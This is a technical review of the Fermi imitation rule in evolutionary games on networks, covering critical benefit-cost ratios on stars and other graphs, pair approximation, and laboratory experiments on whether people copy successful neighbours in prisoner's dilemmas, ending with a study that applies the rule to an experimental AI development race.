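When nodes have different degrees, whether selection favours cooperation depends on how payoffs are totalled. If payoffs are averaged, combining two of Zhang and colleagues' formulas gives a critical ratio of −τ̄, where τ̄ is the mean meeting time across a link. This ratio is negative on every connected network in which no node is linked to itself. Under weak selection, Fermi imitation therefore never favours cooperation in the donation game on these networks.

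Zhang and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the game change. In their model, two neighbours who both cooperate play for a benefit b₁ next time, and all other pairs play for a smaller benefit b₂. On large regular networks, selection under pairwise comparison then favours cooperation if b₁ − b₂ is more than about 2c. This threshold applies only while b₂/c is small compared with the number of nodes, N. With 100 nodes and b₂ = 100c, the difference has to be more than about 4c.

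With accumulated payoffs, some heterogeneous networks do favour cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues proved that this always requires b to be larger than c. They analysed one family of networks in detail, in which m central nodes are linked to one another and to all the outer nodes, and the outer nodes are linked only to the central ones. As the number of outer nodes grows, the critical ratio approaches 4m − 1. This limit is 3 for one central node and 23 for six.

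Other networks do not favour cooperation at any ratio. McAvoy and colleagues generated random networks of 100 nodes in which every pair was linked with the same probability. When links were rare, the critical ratio was positive, but with somewhat more links it could be negative, which rules out cooperation. They also studied a real friendship network, a karate club that later split in two. Cooperation could evolve in the whole club and in one of the groups after the split, but not in the other.

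All these conditions assume weak selection, which is a strict requirement on a heterogeneous network with accumulated payoffs. β must be small enough that selection stays weak even in comparisons with the largest hub, and that the bias does not build up over the many comparisons before a takeover. Zhang and colleagues point to research suggesting that no efficient method of calculation exists for arbitrary selection strength.

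### The star

On a star, the meeting times take only two values, one for the hub and a leaf and one for two leaves. Again let N count only the leaves. The equations then give 

τ(hub, leaf) = (3N − 1)/(N + 1)

τ(leaf, leaf) = 4N/(N + 1)

With accumulated payoffs, the condition for cooperation becomes

b/c > (3N − 1)(N + 1)/(N² − 6N + 1)

provided that the denominator is positive, which takes at least six leaves.

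| Leaves | Critical b/c, accumulated payoffs | Critical b/c, averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 6 | 119 | none |
| 10 | 7.8 | none |
| 100 | 3.2 | none |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | none |

In 2014, Maciejewski and colleagues had found the same limit of 3 by a different method. A star's state is defined by the hub's strategy and the number of cooperating leaves. This gives only 2(N + 1) distinguishable states, so they could write down the takeover probabilities and expand them for small β. For averaged payoffs they obtained the condition b/c < −3 in the limit, which cannot hold when the benefit b and cost c are both positive.

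Accumulated payoffs help cooperation because a cooperating hub collects donations from all its cooperating leaves, while a defecting leaf collects only one donation. A defecting hub loses its donors as the leaves copy it.

McAvoy and colleagues report that the death-birth rule never favours cooperation in the donation game on a star, although it does on many regular networks. The rule compares the payoffs of nodes two steps apart. On a star, two steps from the hub lead back to the hub and two steps from a leaf lead to a leaf, so the hub's large total payoff is never compared with a leaf's. No update rule favours cooperation more than the others do on every network.

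How donors split their benefits matters as much as how recipients total them. Suppose each cooperator incurs a single cost c and divides a benefit b among its neighbours. On a star with 100 leaves, the critical ratio b/c calculated from the meeting times is then only 0.06, so selection can favour cooperators even when the benefit they provide is smaller than the cost. McAvoy and colleagues also analysed this game under stronger selection, on a star of 500 nodes with b = 0.1 and c = 1. If new strategies arise rarely, the population spends up to 64% of its time in full cooperation. In that state, the hub's payoff is 48.9 and every other node's is about −1.

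#### Where copying errors arise

Comparing φ_C with φ_D assumes that a new strategy appears at a random node, and equally often in both uniform populations. Copying errors need not meet either condition. Maciejewski and colleagues describe a population that alternates between full cooperation and full defection. The share of time it spends in each depends on the takeover probability and on how often errors occur.

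In a fully cooperating star with accumulated payoffs, copying errors occur mostly at the leaves, where a new defector has little chance of taking over. But the leaves copy the high-earning hub more often, so there is more copying overall and therefore more errors. In a fully defecting star everyone earns zero, so neither effect occurs.

For large stars under weak selection, the critical ratio is 3. It would fall to 2 if we counted only where the errors occur, while no ratio would be high enough to favour cooperation if we counted only how many there are. When we count both, the two effects cancel exactly.

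The same cancellation occurs on every network. To first order in β, a node's error rate changes in proportion to the difference between its neighbours' mean payoff and its own. Without selection, the chance that an error at a node takes over the population is proportional to the node's degree. Multiplying the change in error rate by this chance and summing over all nodes counts each link twice with opposite signs, so the total is zero. Where errors occur therefore affects the comparison only under stronger selection, or if the modeller includes just one of the two effects.

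#### Testing the choice of zero

When payoffs are accumulated, adding a constant κ to every payoff changes the payoff difference at each mixed link by κ(k_j − k_i). Setting R = 1 and P = 0 therefore loses generality, contrary to what Maciejewski and colleagues claim.

The weak-selection threshold still holds. If the new strategy starts at a random node and copying ignores payoffs, every node is equally likely to hold it at any later time. The extra terms then average to zero on any network, including a star.

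At stronger selection, the choice of which outcome pays zero can reverse the result. The next table gives exact values for a star with ten leaves, b = 20, c = 1 and β = 0.02. The first row uses the unmodified donation game, and the second subtracts 19 from every payoff so that mutual cooperation pays zero instead of mutual defection. The last column accounts for where and how often copying errors arise, assuming they are rare.

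| R, S, T, P | φ_C | φ_D | Share of time in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, −1, 20, 0 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 89% |
| 0, −20, 1, −19 | 0.036 | 0.102 | 4% |

The hub's total payoff changes by 190 and a leaf's by 19, a difference of 171. Even at β = 0.02, this shifts the exponent in the Fermi function by 3.4, so selection is no longer weak. The claim of generality therefore holds for Maciejewski and colleagues' weak-selection formula for φ_C and φ_D, but not for their simulations on scale-free networks with accumulated payoffs.

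### Stronger selection and the average of a curve

When selection is not weak, the mean payoff difference no longer determines the direction of change. Suppose a regular network has three mixed links, at which the cooperators are ahead by 1, ahead by 1 and behind by 4. The mean difference is −2/3, so weak selection favours defection. In the exact formula, each link contributes tanh(βΔ/2), which lies between −1 and 1. At β = 1 the three contributions add up to −0.04. At β = 10 they add up to 1, and the number of cooperators is expected to rise. Under strong selection, the expected change depends mainly on how many links have the cooperator ahead, and very little on the size of the payoff differences.

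For this reason, cooperators can persist for a long time on a lattice when selection is strong, as they did in the simulations by Szabó and colleagues, although weak selection never favours them on a regular network.

Because of the same curvature, putting the average payoff difference into the Fermi function doesn't generally give the average copying probability. At β = 1, payoff differences of 0 and 8 give an average copying probability of 0.75, while their mean of 4 gives 0.982. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* stresses this point and keeps the whole distribution of neighbourhoods in its equations.

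#### Pair approximation

Pair approximation tracks links instead of individual nodes. On a regular network with two strategies, a link can join two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. The shares of these three kinds of link add up to 1, so two of them are enough to describe the state.

1. From the shares of links, work out how likely a cooperator's neighbour is to cooperate, and likewise for a defector's neighbour.
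2. For a mixed link, treat the other k − 1 neighbours of each end as independent draws with these probabilities.
3. Calculate both payoffs and the Fermi function for every possible combination of neighbours.
4. Average the results, each weighted by its probability, and update the shares of links.

If M is the share of mixed links and one unit of time contains N steps, the share of cooperators x changes at the rate

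dx/dt = (M/2) × average of tanh(β(π_j − π_i)/2)

In itself this equation is exact for the expected change. The approximation lies in the second step, which supplies the distribution of payoff differences.

In one example, a donation game has b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours per node, and a randomly chosen half of the nodes cooperate. At a mixed link, the cooperator and the defector each have three other neighbours, of which zero to three cooperate. The cooperator's accumulated payoff minus the defector's ranges from −16 to 2 and averages −7. At β = 1, the Fermi function of −7 is 0.0009, but averaging the function over all combinations gives 0.043, which is 48 times as much. Nearly all of this average comes from the few links where the cooperator has two or three more cooperating neighbours than the defector, not counting each other.

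*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* compares pair approximation with simulations at β = 5 and averaged payoffs. Each link in its model switches between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which cooperating is always better, so there are six kinds of link instead of three. The well-mixed equations predict that a population that starts with at most 20% cooperators ends in full defection, and one that starts with at least 40% ends in full cooperation.

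On a random network of 10,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, cooperation rose from every starting share in the simulations, even from 1%. Pair approximation predicted this closely. With four neighbours per node, the simulated population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation, as predicted, but more slowly. Pair approximation was less accurate for the square lattice. It gives the same equations for the lattice as for a random network with four neighbours per node, but the lattice's many short loops make the strategies of a node's neighbours depend on one another.

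The method is also harder to apply when degrees are unequal, because a hub's payoff has a different distribution from a leaf's, and each combination of degrees and strategies therefore needs its own link share. With 20 different degrees there are 40 kinds of node and 820 kinds of link. There may also be too few hubs of the same degree for averages to describe them. Since the equations contain no random fluctuations, they do not give the chance that a finite population ends up with one strategy or the other.

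### The game a population appears to play

Pinheiro and colleagues (2012) instead measured the direction of change from simulations. In any state, a program can calculate the chance that the next step adds a cooperator and the chance that it removes one, without carrying out the step. They recorded the difference between these chances throughout many runs, then averaged it over all states with the same number of cooperators. They call the result the average gradient of selection.

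Each mixed link contributes

(1/N) × (f(π_j − π_i)/k_i − f(π_i − π_j)/k_j)

to the gradient in a given state. In the example with a defector that earns 3 from two links and a cooperator that earns 7 from five, this is 0.487/N at β = 1. Where the average gradient is positive, cooperators tend to increase, and where it is negative they tend to decrease. Plotted against the share of cooperators, it has the same role as the replicator equation in a well-mixed population. The curve can be compared with those of the familiar games.

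In these simulations everyone played a prisoner's dilemma, for which the gradient in a well-mixed population is negative at every share of cooperators. On homogeneous networks, however, the measured gradient changed from positive to negative as cooperators became more common, so the population moved towards a mixture of the two strategies, as in a snowdrift game. On scale-free networks it changed from negative to positive, so cooperators declined below a certain share and spread above it, as in a stag hunt. Maciejewski and colleagues describe the same contrast as coexistence on homogeneous networks and coordination on heterogeneous ones.

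Their setting with T = 1.01 and S = −0.01, a donation game with b = 1.01 and c = 0.01, helps to explain the first result. On a network with four neighbours per node, a cooperator earns 0.97 more than a neighbouring defector if it has one more cooperating neighbour, and only 0.04 less if both have the same number. At β = 10, a defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.9999 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Small groups of cooperators can therefore grow where their members have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors at the group's edge. When defectors are rare, each has mostly cooperating neighbours and tends to earn more than they do.

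The average gradient can be computed at any selection strength and on any network small enough to simulate. But it describes only completed runs, so a new network or β requires new ones. It also depends on how the runs began and how long they lasted. Randomly placed cooperators have fewer cooperating neighbours than cooperators that have had time to form clusters, so the gradient for the same number of cooperators changes during a run. Pinheiro and colleagues found that the apparent game changes with these local arrangements.

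On a heterogeneous network, the gradient can be nonzero even when payoffs have no influence. At β = 0, the mixed link in the example contributes (1/2 − 1/5)/(2N) = 0.15/N, because the defector has fewer links and is therefore more likely to pick the cooperator than the cooperator is to pick the defector. If cooperators occupy the hubs, their number is therefore expected to rise without selection. Recording W, the total degree of cooperators, alongside their number separates this effect from selection, because the expected change in W is zero in every state at β = 0.

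## Checking the rule against how people revise their strategies

Experiments can test whether people imitate as the Fermi rule predicts, because a computer records every choice and payoff. Participants play for money with a few anonymous neighbours. In each round they either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Afterwards they see what each neighbour chose and, in most experiments, what each neighbour earned.

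Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues placed students on small lattices (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used a larger lattice in Madrid (*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, 2010). Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues compared a lattice with a heterogeneous network in an experiment run from Zaragoza (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). Grujić and Lenaerts showed only some participants their neighbours' earnings (*Do people imitate when making decisions?*, 2020).

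| Experiment | Participants | Network | R, S, T, P | Rounds | Neighbours' earnings on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, in groups of 16 | 4 × 4 lattice, four neighbours, fixed for 240 people and new each round for 160 | €0.30, 0, 0.40, 0.10 | 25 | Totals |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 169 | 13 × 13 lattice, eight neighbours | 7, 0, 10, 0 | 47 | Totals |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 | 25 × 25 lattice, four neighbours (625 people); heterogeneous, 2 to 16 neighbours (604 people) | 7, 0, 10, 0 | 51 | Rescaled by degree |
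| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144, in groups of 16 | 4 × 4 lattice, four neighbours | 5, 0, 6, 1 | 50 | Totals for 80 people, nothing for 64 |

In all four experiments, between 50% and 70% of participants cooperated at first. Cooperation then fell to between 15% and 40%.

### Estimating β from decisions

Since the odds of copying are exp(βΔ), a researcher can estimate β with a logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of switching:

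ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βΔ

Here p is the probability that a participant switches, and the Fermi rule requires α = 0.

We cannot tell from the data which neighbour a participant looked at, so Traulsen and colleagues used the best-earning neighbour with the other strategy. They estimated β at 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. Using the average payoff of all neighbours with the other strategy gave 1.15. At β = 1.20, a participant who is €0.40 behind switches with probability 0.62, and the probability is only 0.87 at €1.60, the largest possible gap in this game. The fitted rule is therefore far from a strict step function, but Traulsen and colleagues consider selection too strong for weak-selection results to apply reliably.

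Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) refitted the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Their estimates were 0.15 for fixed neighbours and 0.17 for changing ones, with no significant difference. These values are probably per ten cents, the unit on the participants' displays, which would explain why they look much lower.

Two results do not fit the Fermi rule. At equal payoffs the rule gives everyone a switching probability of 0.5, but when Traulsen and colleagues fitted cooperators and defectors separately, they got 0.53 for cooperators and 0.31 for defectors. Under Fermi imitation, people also never switch to a strategy that none of their neighbours uses, yet cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected in 28% of 45 cases, and defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated in 25% of 1,400 cases.

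Logit response allows such switches, but it does not fit these numbers either. Defecting always raised a participant's own payoff by €0.40, so under this rule more than half of those cooperators should have defected. Logit response could match the data only if people passed up many opportunities to revise.

### Adding rival predictors

Switching may rise with the payoff difference without being caused by it. People might respond to their own gain from switching, or simply to how many neighbours cooperate. A regression can include all three:

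ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β(π_j − π_i) + γg_i + δx_i

As before, g_i is the participant's gain from switching and x_i is the share of neighbours who cooperate. Cooperators and defectors need separate values of α and δ, since having more cooperating neighbours may make one group more likely to keep its strategy and the other more likely to switch. If payoff comparison drives behaviour, β should remain positive when the regression includes the other predictors.

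People can respond to their neighbours' choices and still be following a copying rule. If they draw a role model at random, their probability of switching is the Fermi function averaged over all k neighbours, where each neighbour who already plays the same strategy counts as zero. Even at β = 0, where payoffs have no effect, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours switches with probability 1/2, and one with a single defecting neighbour out of four switches with probability 1/8. To show that payoffs matter, a study has to find that switching depends on them among people with the same number of cooperating neighbours.

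On a regular network, the predictors are hard to separate. In the game of Traulsen and colleagues, the gain from switching is €0.40 for every cooperator and −€0.40 for every defector. The gain therefore contains the same information as the participant's last choice, so no regression can separate their effects. In the Madrid and Zaragoza game, a defector who switches loses 3 for each cooperating neighbour. With four neighbours, the defector's gain is −12x_i, a multiple of the share of cooperating neighbours, x_i.

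When degrees differ, the gain from cooperating becomes −3k_i x_i, where k_i is the participant's number of neighbours and x_i is the share of them who cooperate. Suppose two defectors both see half of their neighbours cooperate, but one has two neighbours and the other has 16. The first would lose 3 by cooperating and the second would lose 24. If the share of cooperators drives behaviour, the two should act alike, whereas under logit response the second should cooperate much less often. Differences in degree also make it possible to test whether participants respond to total or average payoffs, provided that they can see both.

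### The lattice and the heterogeneous network

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues recruited 17- and 18-year-olds from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, and randomly assigned them to the two networks. Cooperation fell almost identically on both, from about 60% to about 30%. On the heterogeneous network, cooperation showed no significant trend with degree, although there were too few hubs for a precise estimate.

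Participants' next choice depended on their own last choice and on the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues had named this pattern "moody conditional cooperation" in the Madrid experiment. The table gives the probability of cooperating, calculated from straight lines fitted to the data. The first row uses Grujić and colleagues' values from the 4 × 4 lattices, where each person had four neighbours.

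| Network | After cooperating: no neighbour cooperated | After cooperating: all did | After defecting: no neighbour cooperated | After defecting: all did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 lattices | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Zaragoza lattice | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Zaragoza heterogeneous network | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Fermi imitation does not explain the last two columns, where defectors with no cooperating neighbour to copy switched to cooperation more often than defectors whose neighbours all cooperated. Logit response conflicts with the difference between the two halves of the table, because under that rule a person's last choice has no effect. It also conflicts with the rise in cooperation among people who had just cooperated, because each additional cooperating neighbour makes defection more profitable in the Zaragoza game.

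Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that the largest difference in payoff per link that a participant could see did not predict the participant's next choice. They concluded that people consider their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already simulated such behaviour with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. The mix reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

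The experiment is a weaker test of accumulated payoffs than its title suggests. To keep participants from working out their neighbours' degrees, the software divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied the result by the viewer's own. In the instructions, a neighbour with two links has earned 10, and a participant with five links sees 10/2 × 5 = 25. The difference on the screen was therefore

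k_i × (π_j/k_j − π_i/k_i)

This is the difference in averaged payoffs multiplied by the viewer's degree. Participants never saw a hub's total payoff, so they could not have copied the hub because its total was large. In simulations, scale-free networks favour cooperation mainly when payoffs are accumulated, so the matching curves do not contradict models that average payoffs.

The low level of cooperation on the lattice isn't strong evidence against Fermi imitation either. T/R was 10/7, or about 1.43, far above the threshold of about 1.07 beyond which cooperators die out under the Fermi rule on a square grid without self-play. The rule therefore predicts less cooperation than was observed, since roughly 30% of choices were still cooperative after 50 rounds.

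### Do neighbours' payoffs matter?

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the three lattice experiments from 2010 and 2012, using only the rounds with fixed neighbours. In 63% to 76% of decisions, people chose what the best earner in their neighbourhood had just played. But defection usually earned the most, so anyone who defected often would appear to copy the best earner. Shuffling the participants' positions on the lattice, which removes any real influence between neighbours, gave similar percentages.

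The Fermi function fitted well only for the 4 × 4 lattices of Traulsen and colleagues, and the payoffs of that game help to explain why. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least 0.40 + 3 × 0.10 = €0.70, and a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 3 × 0.30 = €0.90. The cooperator can therefore be ahead by at most €0.20, while the defector can be ahead by as much as €1.60. So when neighbours with different strategies have very different payoffs, the one who is behind is almost always the cooperator. If cooperators switch more often than defectors for any reason, the measured switching rate will rise with the neighbour's payoff advantage, much like a Fermi curve.

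To remove this effect, the 2014 reanalysis split the decisions by the participant's last choice and by the number of cooperating neighbours, from zero to four. Within these groups, payoff differences no longer predicted switching. Grujić and colleagues then simulated players who followed moody conditional cooperation and ignored payoffs. Their switching, plotted against the payoff difference, resembled the Fermi-like curve from the experiment. Simulated players who followed the fitted Fermi rule did not reproduce moody conditional cooperation.

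The simulations are the stronger part of this argument, because splitting the data leaves few decisions in each group. For example, cooperators with two cooperating neighbours earn €0.60. On the curve that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to cooperators, the probability that these players switch should rise from 0.54 to 0.69 as the best defecting neighbour's payoff goes from €0.70 to €1.60. Cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour made 1,524 decisions. Spread over four possible numbers of cooperating neighbours and four possible payoffs of the best defector, these average about 95 per combination. The 99% margin of error is then about 13 percentage points, so a moderate response to payoffs could go unnoticed.

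#### Hiding the payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts tested this more directly by comparing how people behaved when their neighbours' earnings were visible and when they were hidden. If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, hiding them should change nothing. The overall distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. But the relationship between payoff differences and switching was steeper when people could see the earnings, with a regression slope of 0.064 per point compared with 0.026 when they could not. The table shows the resulting probabilities of switching.

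| Neighbour's payoff minus participant's | Earnings hidden | Earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The middle column supports the 2014 reanalysis, since payoff differences predicted switching even among people who could not see them. About 40% of the slope in the visible condition could therefore arise without any comparison of payoffs. The remaining 60% is evidence that people respond to their neighbours' success. An estimate of β from an experiment without a hidden-payoff condition may combine both effects and be too high.

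The regression treats all decisions as independent, although they come from only nine groups whose members influenced one another, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty of the result. The regression also leaves out the participant's last choice and the number of cooperating neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that seeing a large gap in earnings may provoke an emotional reaction rather than a decision to imitate. They still consider payoff comparison, as in the Fermi rule, a more plausible description than the earlier experiments had suggested.

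Other explanations do not assume that people compare payoffs with their neighbours. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) attributes the experimental results to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have paid off for them. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with a model in which people weigh self-interest against conformity.

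### Single choices and lasting habits

The experiments lasted about an hour, and behaviour was still changing when they ended. Grujić and colleagues simulated the Fermi rule with an added rate of random choice, which they estimated from the experiment and which declines each round. With their values, about 90% of choices are random in the first round and 29% in round 25. Random choices break up clusters of cooperators, and in these simulations fixed neighbours produced no more cooperation than changing ones, even on a 100 by 100 lattice. Imitation might matter more in a longer experiment, but in Zaragoza the main slow change was that more and more people almost always defected.

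Defenders of the rule can also argue that it describes slower cultural change. Traulsen and colleagues note that most models treat each action as a strategy, whereas people may randomise or follow a plan that spans several rounds. Someone who always responds to the neighbours' last choices switches often between cooperation and defection but never changes plan. Such plans could spread from successful people to less successful ones by Fermi imitation, even if single choices do not follow the rule. A test of this would have to show participants how well a neighbour's plan had done over many rounds, but participants in these experiments saw only the latest round.

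*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) applies the Fermi rule to plans of this kind. Participants played a race online in pairs, without a network, and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it carried a risk of losing everything. This risk could rise to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the model, members of a well-mixed population copy one of four plans: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then repeat the opponent's last choice, or start unsafe and then repeat the opponent's last choice.

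The model correctly predicted a small difference in unsafe choices between the two higher-risk groups and a larger difference between them and the lowest-risk group. It fitted best with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05, whereas the reference version used β = 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02. The fitted β cannot be compared with the 1.20 from the lattice experiment because the payoffs have a different scale. Matching three groups with two adjustable parameters is a lenient test, and it checks how often people chose the unsafe option, not whether they copied anyone.
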